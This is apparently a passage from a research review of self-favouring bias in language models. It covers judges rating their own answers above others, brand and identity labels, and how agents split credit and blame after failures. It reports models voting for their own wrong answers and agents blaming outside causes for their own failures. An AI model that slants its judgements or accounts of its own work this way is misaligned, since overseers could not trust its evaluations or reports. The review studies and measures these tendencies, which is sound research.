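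However, telling a model that it wrote an argument can sway it even when its first answer was correct. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, had seven models answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. When a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong option, which the same model had written on instruction in a separate session. The models abandoned their correct answers 48.7% of the time on average. The rate rose to 55.7% when the prompt added that the model itself had written the argument in an earlier session. It rose in all seven models, by as much as 18.7 points in Qwen3.5-4B and as little as 0.5 in Llama-3.1-8B, which already abandoned 97.3% of its correct answers without being told it was the author.

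This is good evidence that the added sentence has an effect, but weaker evidence of favouritism. The comparison prompt named no author, so attributing the argument to another model might also have raised the rate. In addition, according to the added sentence, the model produced the reasoning when asked the same question. This implies that the model once reached a different answer, which could reasonably make it less sure of its current one. Nikeghbal and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning modes, so it is unclear whether a model that worked through the argument first would be swayed as easily.

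### Brand names and reputation

Chae and colleagues wrote "another language model" instead of "Gemini" because a brand name would identify both whether the work is the judge's own and which company's product it came from. If "Claude" has a good reputation in the text that models learn from, every judge, including Claude, may score work higher under that name. Claude will then appear to favour itself, even if it would do the same for any product with that reputation.

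In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a blog post for ten titles. The three models then chose the best post for each title and rated all the posts. They did this with no author labels, with true labels, and with two arrangements of false labels. The name "Claude" generally raised scores and the name "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the post. Claude's votes for its own posts fell from 60% to 18.48% when those posts were labelled "Gemini".

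With no labels, Claude chose its own posts 46.7% of the time, so the true label had added 13.3 points. Some of that increase may come from the name's reputation rather than self-favouring, because ChatGPT's votes for Claude's posts also rose by 11 points under the true label. If the name influences both judges equally, self-favouring can account for only about 2 of Claude's 13 points.

Reputation can also hide self-favouring or make a model seem modest. Gemini chose its own posts 45.3% of the time without labels, but only 11.32% of the time with true labels. When the same posts were labelled "Claude", Gemini chose them 51.35% of the time. Under the false labels, Claude gave 54.15% of its votes to posts labelled "ChatGPT". These figures do not support Saraf and colleagues' claim that judges given false labels consistently favoured what they believed to be their own posts. The test used only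 ten titles, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

Showing every judge every brand name can remove some of this. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), the economist Sergey Popov gave Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon four documents he had written himself, and changed only the filename, such as "Document_from_Claude.md". Each judge scored each version 152 times for quality of writing. Compared with the two rival names, a judge's own brand name lowered the score by 0.04 points out of 10 for GPT and 0.10 for Claude, and raised it by 0.05 for Gemini.

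Each brand name in this design is one judge's own and a rival's to the other two. If the judges agree about each brand's reputation, its effect cancels out in the average of the three differences, which is −0.03. Popov then repeated the test with 90 texts written by the three companies' models. When judges scored texts from their own family, their own brand name added 0.02 points for GPT and Claude, and 0.16 for Gemini. These effects are much smaller than those Saraf and colleagues found, though Popov tested newer models on different tasks.

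Some individual documents showed larger effects than the averages. Claude took 0.56 points off a book extract when the filename named Claude instead of a rival, but added 0.75 points to an economics exam answer. Neither a reputation nor a general preference for its own work would produce opposite results on two documents. A test that used only one of them would have shown a strong bias, and Popov's repeated scoring would have made the estimate look very precise.

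Anonymous labels avoid brand reputations because every judge gets the same two phrases and neither names a product, but the labels can still carry other associations. In Chae and colleagues' test, "another language model" attributes the selection to a machine, while "your own selection" does not mention machines. A judge that rated machine-made work lower in general would give lower scores under the first label even if it did not favour itself. Popov's judges scored model-written texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under the names of AI models than under human names. That is about 1% of the scale, so a similar penalty would probably explain only part of the 7% gap. Adding a label that attributes the selection to a human writer would help show how much.

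### Telling a model who it is

A brand name in the prompt can reveal self-favouring only if the model judging knows its own brand. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, discovered by accident that models do not always know this. They gave models two names, such as GPT and Gemini, with a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, and asked them to write one of the names after each word. On the public ChatGPT website, GPT-4o sorted 98.4% of the words in its own favour against Gemini. Through the programming interface that researchers normally use, the figure was 52.7%, about what chance would give.

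The website's hidden instructions apparently begin by telling the model that it is ChatGPT, and the programming interface has no such line. Asked there which version of Claude it was, GPT-4o replied that it was Claude 2.0. Lehr and colleagues added one sentence to the system prompt to tell the model its identity, and sometimes gave it a false one:

| System prompt | Words GPT-4o sorted in favour of GPT over Gemini |
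|---|---|
| No stated identity | 52.7% |
| Told that it is ChatGPT | 94.3% |
| Told that it is Gemini | 0.2% |

The preference followed the stated identity rather than the real one. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly in most cases, but when told it was ChatGPT, it only became roughly neutral between the two. Models from four other families also preferred their true identity, but this preference weakened or reversed when they were told a false one.

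Reputation cannot explain this, because models treated the same name well or badly depending on which model they were told they were. Lehr and colleagues also obtained the effect with "Kingo", an invented model with no reputation. To check whether merely mentioning a name made it more attractive, they told models "You are not ChatGPT". This did not produce the same preference for GPT, and often strengthened the preference for the other model.

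Lehr and colleagues also considered role-play as an explanation, in which a model told that it is ChatGPT acts as a loyal ChatGPT would. Adding an instruction to be neutral left Gemini's bias unchanged, which they take as evidence against role-play. This evidence is not very strong, since a model could ignore the instruction and keep playing the part.

The near-total preferences are also partly due to the task. A model that must attach "love" and "hate" to two product names has no relevant facts to use, so a single line about its identity can decide every answer. When Lehr and colleagues asked for more substantive judgements, the differences were much smaller. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave an average rating of 5.17 to a job candidate who had praised GPT and 4.98 to one who had praised Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it rated them 5.05 and 5.12 respectively. Models significantly favoured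 the option linked to their stated identity in 20 of 24 such comparisons, which also covered security software and medical chatbots.

None of these tests asked a model to judge its own work, so they establish a preference for whatever shares the model's name, which is broader than self-attribution bias. They also matter for interpreting tests with brand labels. In Saraf and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's votes for its own posts fell by 5.3 points when the posts were labelled "ChatGPT". If the prompt didn't tell GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, it may have treated the name as just another brand.

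## Who gets the blame after a failure

Researchers usually test for self-serving bias by telling a model that it has succeeded or failed at a task, then asking how much the result was due to the model itself. Malberg and colleagues adapted their version from 1970s experiments on people. The model plays a manager, such as one running clinical trials for a drug company, who has failed at a task in one prompt and succeeded in the other. It then rates, on a seven-point scale, how far internal factors explain its performance.

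Each model answered 1,000 such pairs, five for each of 200 managerial scenarios. GPT-4o's average score was 0.59, roughly what a model would get by answering 7 after a success and 3 after a failure. This was unusually high compared with the average for all 20 models, which was at most 0.24. Malberg and colleagues rank the biases by that average, and self-serving bias ranks below one that averages 0.24.

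The model does not carry out any task in this test, so it can only answer from its expectations, and Bem's argument about people who expect to succeed applies to it directly. The test also lacks a comparison with anyone else, so a model that explains everybody's successes by ability and everybody's failures by circumstances would get a high score without favouring itself.

There is some evidence that models do this. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, gave three models one-sentence stories about other people, such as a student who wins a mathematics competition or fails a programming class. The model chose between four explanations, and the score was

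(*p*(effort) + *p*(ability)) − (*p*(difficulty) + *p*(luck)),

where each *p* is the probability that the model gives to that explanation. Raj and colleagues report that models tended to explain success by effort or ability, and failure by difficulty or luck. The models differed a good deal, however. Aya-Expanse-8B, the smallest, favoured difficulty and luck for both outcomes, while Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B leaned towards effort and ability.

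A better test would therefore ask the same questions about a colleague and subtract:

(own success − own failure) − (colleague's success − colleague's failure).

If a model rates internal causes at 7 after a success and 3 after a failure for itself, and at 7 and 4 for a colleague, only one point of the four-point gap in its self-ratings is specific to itself. Malberg et al. did not test how models rate a colleague, so we can't tell how much of GPT-4o's score of 0.59 is self-serving.

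### Credit and blame in a shared game

In a game, the model's choices help decide the outcome. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared 800 simulated agents playing a foraging game with 764 people who had played it before. A player picks one of nine locations. Each step outwards increases both the reward and the chance of a predator attack, which causes a fixed loss.

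Players spend 120 rounds alone and then 60 with a partner. In the shared rounds, each player independently chooses a location, and the pair forages at the midpoint. They split the reward or loss equally. Each player then rates their own share of the credit for a harvest, or the blame for an attack, on a five-level scale from 0 to 1.

All the agents were copies of Llama-3.3-70B. Without further instructions, the copies varied much less in their willingness to take risks than people do, so Okada and colleagues told each agent that it was cautious, neutral or bold.

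People claimed 0.081 more of the credit than of the blame. For the agents, the difference was 0.031, partly because they chose the midpoint of the scale, an equal split, on 74% of trials and never chose the top level. The bias was about as consistent across agents as across people. Divided by the standard deviation between players, it was 0.43 for the agents and 0.48 for people.

| Player's location compared with the partner's | People: credit | People: blame | Agents: credit | Agents: blame |
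|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 0.469 | 0.300 | 0.434 | 0.430 |
| Same | 0.524 | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Riskier | 0.656 | 0.619 | 0.656 | 0.568 |

Players who chose the safer location can fairly claim more credit for a harvest than blame for an attack, because their choice made an attack less likely. Most of the human bias comes from these players. The agents' bias comes mainly from the riskier partner, who claimed 0.656 of the credit but accepted only 0.568 of the blame after making an attack more likely. This gap is harder to justify, although one could argue that the riskier choice also made the harvest bigger. The agents' lower average bias therefore doesn't show that they judged themselves more fairly than people did.

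The agents' descriptions may also have contributed to this pattern. In three of the four types of pair, the two agents had different descriptions, and the one described as bolder would usually have been the riskier partner. An agent playing a bold character might accept less blame because that suits the character.

People who gave more weight to their partner's preferences when choosing a location also showed less bias in dividing responsibility (a correlation of −0.25). The correlation was weaker in the agents (−0.15) and was no longer significant after Okada and colleagues controlled for the distance between the partners' choices. They warn against relying on agents' own accounts for oversight, because what an agent writes about responsibility may reveal little about how it makes decisions. The study used a single model with assigned characters, so it is a first measurement and does not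 establish a general result.

### The same failure read from two roles

The actor-observer test keeps the outcome the same and changes the model's role. Malberg and colleagues included an early version, in which a model explained a controversial action either as the person who did it or as an onlooker. GPT-4o scored 0.18, far below its 0.59 for self-serving bias. Li and colleagues built a larger test, the Ambiguous Failure Benchmark, around failures by agents.

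GPT-5.1 wrote the 200 failures. In half of them, an agent carries out a request from a human user, and in the other half, the request comes from a planning agent. The failures cover ten kinds of work, including coding, translation and customer service. In each one, the agent follows the request literally but delivers something unsuitable, so either side could be at fault. In one case, an agent asks another to clean up a file that contains unused code. The second agent deletes twelve lines, including an old function, and leaves the test files alone. The request was vague about what "clean up" covered, but the second agent could have asked what it meant.

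The model under test reads each record twice. One system prompt says that the model itself did the work, and the other says that another agent did it and that the model is reviewing it. Each time, the model must choose between an internal cause, meaning the agent, and an external one. The two answers can combine in four ways:

| | As reviewer, blames the agent | As reviewer, names an outside cause |
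|---|---|---|
| **As actor, blames the agent** | Agent blamed in both roles | Reverse asymmetry |
| **As actor, names an outside cause** | Actor-observer asymmetry | Agent excused in both roles |

With a human user, GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles in 94 of the 100 failures, showed the asymmetry in 5 and showed the reverse in 1. It never excused the agent in both roles. With two agents, it blamed the agent in both roles in 42 cases, excused it in both in 32, showed the asymmetry in 23 and showed the reverse in 3.

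| Model | With a user: blames agent in both roles | Asymmetry | Reverse | Between agents: blames agent in both roles | Asymmetry | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 5 | 1 | 42 | 23 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 72 | 22 | 1 | 33 | 23 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 17 | 1 | 32 | 23 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83 | 13 | 2 | 31 | 31 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 51 | 29 | 4 | 32 | 29 | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 74 | 18 | 3 | 28 | 25 | 4 |

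According to the paper's abstract, changing the role triggers the asymmetry in over 20% of cases for most models. This is true of all six models when the failure is between agents, but only of GPT-5 and Qwen3-4B when it involves a user. Across both halves of the benchmark combined, four models exceed 20%, GPT-5-mini is exactly at 20%, and GPT-5.1 is at 14%. The claim is therefore fair for the benchmark as a whole, but it doesn't hold for failures that involve a human user.

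GPT-5.1 showed the bias in 5% of cases with a user, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that more capable models have less of it. The results between agents do not support this, since GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini each showed the bias in 23 cases. In the cases with a user, GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in 95 of 100, even when the prompt told it that it was the agent. The bias was possible only in the other five cases, and it appeared in all of them.

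Li and colleagues leave open why GPT-5.1 blames the agent so readily when a human is involved. It may be deferring to the user, or the result may come from how the failures were written. For the half involving a human, the instructions told GPT-5.1 to have the user leave out a requirement that would seem obvious to a person, and a fair judge might well say that the agent should have guessed it. Running the same records with "user" replaced by "planning agent" would help to tell these explanations apart, but nobody has reported doing this.

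For the failures with a user, the role prompts differ in the model's job as well as in authorship. One describes the model as a helpful assistant and the other as a quality reviewer. A reviewer's job is to find faults, so the second prompt might produce more blame regardless of who did the work. A third prompt, describing the model as a quality reviewer of its own work, would separate the effect of the job from the effect of authorship.

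The forced choice probably also makes the asymmetry look larger. A model that would otherwise divide responsibility equally must still pick one side, and a small influence from the role can then decide its answer. In Okada and colleagues' game, agents could choose an equal split and did so about three quarters of the time.

### How many of the changes are chance

A model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, so some of the changes between roles would have happened even if the role had stayed the same. Running each role several times on the same failure and counting how often the answer changes would measure this directly. Li and colleagues ran each role once per failure and report no repeats.

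The reverse cases offer a rough substitute. Suppose the role has no effect, and a model names an outside cause with probability *p* each time it reads a certain record. The asymmetry and its reverse then each occur with probability *p*(1 − *p*). Chance adds equally to both counts on average, so subtracting the reverse count from the asymmetry count removes its average effect.

For GPT-5.1, subtracting the reverse cases leaves 23 − 3 = 20 cases in 100 between agents, and 5 − 1 = 4 with a user. The other models range from 13 (GPT-5) to 26 (Qwen3-4B) between agents, and from 11 (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 25 (Qwen3-4B) with a user. The reverse cases might not all be noise, since a role could push some answers the other way, but the difference is still a fair measure of the average shift.

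If every change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur about 22% of the time, so GPT-5.1's result with users is compatible with chance. A split at least as uneven as 23 to 3 would occur less than once in 10,000 times. Of the 12 results in the table, 11 would occur less than 5% of the time by chance, and the weakest of these is GPT-5's 23 to 10 between agents. The asymmetry in this benchmark is therefore real, although some of the individual changes are noise.

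### Failures with a known cause

The ambiguous failures have no right answer, so Li and colleagues measured error with two existing question sets. FinQA requires calculations from financial reports, and Spider requires database queries. A first stage retrieves evidence, and a second stage writes a program that computes the answer from it.

The second stage is the agent being judged. The fault is labelled external if evidence the agent needed was missing, and internal if it had all the necessary evidence and still got the answer wrong. A third label covers complete evidence with a correct answer. This rule can be checked automatically, but it doesn't account for what the agent did with incomplete evidence. An agent that made up a missing figure counts as blameless, although a careful one would have reported the gap.

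Li and colleagues then tried to reduce the asymmetry in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They first used a prompt with three steps, called thesis, antithesis and synthesis. In the thesis, the model states the reaction that fits its role, such as an executor's complaint that the context was incomplete. It checks that reaction against the evidence in the antithesis, then settles on a cause and a remedy in the synthesis.

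They also trained the model to reason this way, and called the result ReTAS. GPT-5.1 was given the correct diagnosis and wrote two examples for each question, one starting from the perspective of a defensive actor and the other from that of a critical reviewer. Both had to reach the same verdict. Qwen3-4B first learned to imitate these examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for using the format, giving the right verdict and producing the right final answer.

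| Qwen3-4B | FinQA: asymmetry | FinQA: correct verdicts | Spider: asymmetry | Spider: correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed roles | 22.7% | 50.0% | 22.2% | 35.4% |
| Structured prompt | 14.1% | 57.6% | 15.6% | 45.8% |
| After training | 5.4% | 71.2% | 10.2% | 61.4% |

Much of the improvement came from the reward for correct verdicts. When Li and colleagues left it out and kept the reward for correct answers, the asymmetry on FinQA was 16.8%. This suggests that rewarding a model for solving the task does not teach it to diagnose its failures evenly.

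The prompts in the two-role condition, however, explicitly cast the model as a defensive executor or a critical observer, so the starting figure of 22.7% does not measure spontaneous bias. A model that follows such prompts will give conflicting judgments in the two roles. The drop to 5.4% shows that training made the model less responsive to an assigned attitude. This is useful in a system that assigns such roles, but it is weak evidence of how a model behaves when nobody has told it to be defensive.

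Greater accuracy could also explain much of the improvement. A model that always found the true cause would give the same verdict in both roles, even if it tended to favour itself. The trained model still changed its verdict between roles in 12.4% of FinQA cases and 21.9% of Spider cases, so many of the remaining changes no longer follow the actor-observer pattern.

The trained model's 61.4% accuracy on Spider is less impressive than it looks. Of the 1,034 evaluation cases, 672 had a correct answer and no fault. If the reported accuracy covers all of them, a program that always returned "no fault" would do better, scoring 65.0%. On FinQA, always choosing the most common label would score only 42%, so the model's 71.2% is evidence of real skill.

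The ambiguous failures are the best evidence that training did more than improve accuracy, because they have no correct cause to find. After training on FinQA alone, the model showed the asymmetry in 11 of the 100 failures between agents, down from 29. It also blamed the agent less often than before in failures that involved a user.

Li and colleagues tested whether disagreement over blame does practical harm by having a Qwen3-4B seller haggle with a tougher QwQ-32B buyer. The seller made a total profit of $157 without reflection between rounds. Its profit fell to $135 when it debated responsibility with a reviewer, and was $168 with the three-step structure. They give no margin of error, and the $11 gain over no reflection could easily be luck.

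### A gap that distance explains

An experiment can still have confounds when the researcher sets the true cause of the failure. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated a supply chain with six steps, from certifying raw material to delivering the product to a shop. Each step had one agent, which filed a report. Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five steps, and an agent that noticed a problem could say where it thought the problem began. The six steps either all belonged to one company or were divided among three or six companies.

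He considered the hypothesis that agents are worse at tracing a fault to their own company than to another. The raw figures seemed to support it strongly:

| Agents' model | Number of companies | Correct when the fault was in the agent's own company | Correct when it was in another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3 | 13.4% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 6.1% | 37.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 42.5% | 59.6% |
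| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 18.5% | 63.8% |

The gap between the two columns reflects the agents' positions in the chain as well as any loyalty to a company. With six companies, a fault in an agent's own company is always at that agent's own step. The agent finds the defect in its incoming material and naturally assumes that it came from further up, while agents further down see the same defect from a distance.

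A tendency to blame the first step can produce such a gap even if agents don't favour their own companies. GPT-4.1 mini named the first step in 95% of its verdicts on missing records, one of the two kinds of defect. Suppose there are six companies, and every agent from the defect onwards notices it and accuses step 1. When an agent's own company is at fault, the agent is right only if that company runs step 1, which is 1 case in 5 (20%). When another company is at fault, there are 15 combinations of faulty step and later agent, and step 1 is the right answer in 5 of them (33%).

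Arslan's decisive check was a version with a single company, where an agent has no other company to blame. Even then, accuracy among agents one step after the defect ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending on which step contained the defect. He then compared three matched positions with one company and with three, and found accuracies of 97.7% and 97.6% in the first position, 5.4% and 1.6% in the second, and 16.4% and 17.3% in the third. The drop in the second position could reflect a small effect of having other companies to blame, but it is far smaller than the 31-point gap in the raw figures for GPT-4.1 mini.

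Other tests of blame can have the same problem, because the agent that did the work usually has different information from the agent that reviews it. For example, it may have seen the instructions first or the error message directly. Li and colleagues avoid this by showing both roles an identical record. A study that compares the two roles in a working system would have to match what each agent could see.

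An outside reviewer can also adopt other agents' judgments about who is to blame. Arslan gave the agents' reports to an auditor, a different model with no part in the chain. When none of the GPT-4.1 mini agents had named the true origin, the auditor found it in 4.1% of cases, compared with 60.3% when it read the original documents. Deleting the clause that gave each agent's suspected origin raised the auditor's accuracy to 45.2%. When at least one agent had named the true origin, the same deletion lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%.

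The auditor depended just as much on what the agents said when there was no defect. In 7,996 runs with no defect and no complaint from any agent, it never accused anyone. In defect-free runs where an agent had raised a false alarm, it named an innocent party 34.4% of the time for GPT-4.1 mini's reports and 62.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5's. An actor-observer test would therefore underestimate the difference between the roles if the observer read the actor's own explanation, because the observer would tend to repeat it.

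### How models blame other people

The reviewer in an actor-observer test is a neutral reference point only if models judge third parties fairly. Bigelow, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Actual or counterfactual?*, asked ten models to assign responsibility to people working together on a task, and compared the answers with seven existing theories of how people do this. People judged collaborators by the effort they made and the effort they could have made. The models relied mainly on force, meaning how much each person actually contributed. The difference appeared only when the collaboration failed. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, found the same reliance on force in three models, including when they shared out rewards.

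Suppose two people fail to push a stalled car. The stronger one pushes at half strength and still produces more force than the weaker one, who pushes as hard as possible. A judge who considers effort will blame the stronger person for holding back, while a judge who considers only force will blame the weaker one. A model that ignores effort in this way could blame or excuse itself depending on how much of the work it did, without any bias for or against itself.

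Okada and colleagues' game suggests that a similar difference carries over to how models judge their own part. After an attack, each step that a person had gone beyond their partner added 0.066 to the share of blame they accepted, compared with 0.036 for the agents. After a harvest, the figures were much closer, at 0.042 for people and 0.049 for agents. Part of the apparent reluctance to accept blame may therefore come from a different rule for judging failures in general.

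The wording of the question matters for the same reason. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) follows a theory by the psychologist Bernard Weiner in distinguishing between causing an outcome, being responsible for it and deserving blame for it. On this account, mitigating circumstances can reduce blame even when the person remains responsible. The coding agent's five-second limit could be the main cause of the timeout, but the agent could still deserve little blame if nobody had told it that some queries were slow. Li and colleagues asked for the primary cause, while Okada and colleagues asked for shares of credit and blame. A model could therefore accept that it caused a failure in the first test and reject the blame in the second without contradicting itself.

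Models' judgements of third parties also depend on those parties' gender. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) tested four models on posts in which someone describes a dispute and asks whether they were in the wrong. Making the other party a woman multiplied the odds of a verdict against the poster by 2.7 in Qwen-32B and by 9.2 in GPT-5 mini. The larger increase would raise a 10% chance of such a verdict to about 50%. Making the poster a woman lowered the odds in all four models, though by less. A test that compares a model's verdict on itself with its verdict on a named programmer could therefore give different results for Anna and Peter, so the experimenter would need to vary the name or leave it out.

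## Does a judge favour its own answers, or only better ones?

Suppose the coding agent compares its own patches with another model's for 100 bugs, and chooses its own for 90 of them. It may favour its own work, or it may write better patches. To tell which, we also need to know how often its patch was actually the better one.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the eight judges together also put its answers first in 69.3% of rankings, far more often than any other model's. The panel ranked Qwen 3.8 27B's answers the worst of the eight. Qwen ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of its competitors, but this was still 0.32 places higher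 than the other judges ranked it. How often a model ranks its own answer above others is therefore weak evidence for or against favouritism.

### Recognition and familiarity

The idea that models favour their own answers is about as old as their use as judges. Zheng and colleagues reported it in 2023, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), this early work found that model judges' verdicts agreed well with people's, but showed a "self-enhancement" bias and were affected by an answer's length and position.

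In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. They then showed each model its own summary beside one by another model or a person, and asked which was better and, separately, which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy without special training.

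Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to identify their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was nearly linear. This also held when they trained a model on one collection of articles and tested it on another.

As a control, they trained other copies to pick the summary that was longer, was more readable or had more vowels, to always answer "1", or to answer at random. These copies fell on the same line. But for two of the controls this was almost inevitable, because a model that always answers "1" scores exactly half on both recognition and preference when each pair is shown in both orders, and a model that answers at random does so on average. The recognition training may also have taught models to pick their own summary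 whenever they had to answer "1" or "2", whatever the question. The experiment is therefore good evidence that recognition and preference go together, but weaker evidence that one causes the other.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for the quality of the summaries. As indirect evidence of bias, they note that when two models judge each other's summaries, their self-preference scores add up to more than 1. This means that on some articles both models prefer their own summary, although at most one of the two summaries can be better.

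But poor judgement can produce the same result. Suppose GPT-4's summaries are better than Llama 2's in 80% of cases. If GPT-4 judges perfectly, its score is 0.8, and if Llama 2 guesses, its score is 0.5. The two scores add up to 1.3 without any favouritism. Llama 2 was in fact close to guessing, since it reversed its choice 89% of the time when the summaries swapped places.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. The usual measure of this is perplexity. If a model gives the successive tokens of a text (words or pieces of words) the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

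perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A text has a perplexity of 10 for a model if the model assigns every token a probability of one in ten, and more predictable text has a lower perplexity. A model's own text usually has a low perplexity for that model, because the model mostly generates tokens to which it assigns a high probability.

Wataoka and colleagues used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two models. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the judge finds a text, then compared pairs that included the judge's own answer with pairs that did not. When the perplexity difference was equal, four of six open models made much the same choices in both kinds of pair. These four models also favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did. Wataoka and colleagues conclude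 that a judge favours its own answers because they are familiar, not because it wrote them.

They could not test this on GPT-4, the most biased judge in their study, because they could not obtain its perplexity values. Most of the models they could test had little self-preference to explain. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of bias between languages, also found only a slight correlation between perplexity and a judge's preference (about −0.3 to −0.4). Familiarity is probably part of the explanation, but much of a judge's preference must come from something else.

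An experimenter can separate recognition from familiarity only by changing one without the other. One way is to have the judge compare its own text with an equally predictable text by another model. The judge should prefer its own text if recognition causes the bias, and have no preference if familiarity does. Panickssery and colleagues suggest paraphrasing a model's text so that the model no longer recognises it. This would work only if the paraphrase were as predictable as the original, but rewording a text usually changes how predictable it is.

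Naming the author is easier, because it leaves the text and its perplexity unchanged. Panickssery and colleagues found that, on one of their two article collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own, even when the label was false. The labels made no clear difference on the other collection, or for Llama 2. When Ansari and colleagues labelled every answer with its author's name, judges favoured their own answers slightly less than before. This is evidence against recognition as the explanation, because a judge that favours answers it recognises as its own should do so more when they are labelled with its name. However, Lehr and colleagues showed that a model may not recognise its own name unless the prompt supplies it.

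The two explanations may also overlap. A model could recognise its own text because the text is predictable to it, which would make familiarity the means of recognition.

### Earned and unearned votes

Given an independent standard of quality, such as a set of tests or a panel of people, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, use four quantities to measure the bias:

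| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Self-preference rate (SP) | How often the judge votes for its own answer |
| Accuracy (Acc) | How often its own answer is better, according to the independent standard |
| Legitimate self-preference (LSP) | How often it votes for its own answer when that answer is better |
| Illegitimate self-preference (ILSP) | How often it votes for its own answer when that answer is worse |

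Accuracy here describes the judge's answers and not its verdicts. Roytburg and colleagues define each rate from the probability the judge gives to its own answer, so a vote can count as 70% for one answer and 30% for the other. The total bias is SP − Acc, the votes that the judge gives itself minus the votes it deserves. Since

SP = Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP,

it follows that

Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP).

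The first product is the unearned credit that the judge gives itself, and the second is the merit that it fails to recognise.

Suppose the agent compares 100 of its patches with another model's, and its own patch is better in 60 cases. It votes for its own patch in 48 of those 60, an LSP of 0.8, and in 16 of the other 40, an ILSP of 0.4. That makes 64 votes for its own patches, 4 more than the number that were better, so the total bias is 0.04. The total bias is this small even though the agent chose its own patch in 40% of the cases where it was the worse one.

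Wataoka and colleagues' data on GPT-4 show the same thing. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed with them in 1,852 of those (an LSP of 94%). In the 278 comparisons where people preferred the other answer, GPT-4 still chose its own 160 times (an ILSP of 58%). Even so, its total bias was just 2 percentage points.

Whether an ILSP of 58% indicates strong favouritism depends heavily on how accurate the human votes are. If people chose the worse answer by chance in 8% of all comparisons, about 170 of GPT-4's 278 apparent losses would really have been wins, and all 160 of its votes for itself in those 278 comparisons could have been correct. The problem is worst for a strong model, because wins that people wrongly recorded as losses easily outnumber its few real losses.

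A judge that guesses can also appear biased. If it flips a coin, its ILSP is 0.5. When its own answers are better in only 30% of comparisons, its total bias is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2, even though it has no preference. When they are better in 70%, its total bias is −0.2, and it seems to undervalue them. Wataoka and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring LSP + ILSP − 1, which is zero for a coin flip and 0.52 for GPT-4.

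### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks whose answers can be checked, to avoid relying on unreliable human votes: mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions from MMLU and short Python programs. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. Each model judged every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

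The models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tasks. They also voted for themselves more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82. Most of these votes were right. When exactly one of the two answers was correct, 96.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself in mathematics went to a correct answer, as did 95.2% of Llama-3.3-70B's. On the other tasks, the figures for these two models were between 81% and 89%.

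This supports the view that strong models mostly favour themselves for good reason, but it doesn't show that they judge well. The 96.6% is the share of self-votes that were correct, whereas LSP is the share of correct answers that received a self-vote. A judge that always voted for itself without reading either answer would also have a high share of correct self-votes if its answers were usually the correct ones.

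Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 55% of all comparisons in mathematics and 52% on MMLU. When its own answer was wrong and its rival's was right, it chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on MMLU. In both areas, stronger models tended to choose their own wrong answers at a higher rate, though they also gave fewer wrong answers. The pattern was weaker in programming.

Chen and colleagues call these votes harmful self-preference and suggest that capable models are overconfident in their own answers. A simpler possible explanation is that a model that solves a problem incorrectly often lacks the knowledge to spot the mistake. If its own answer is 12, it will tend to choose any solution that ends in 12, even one it didn't write.

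### Replacing the judge's mistake with another model's

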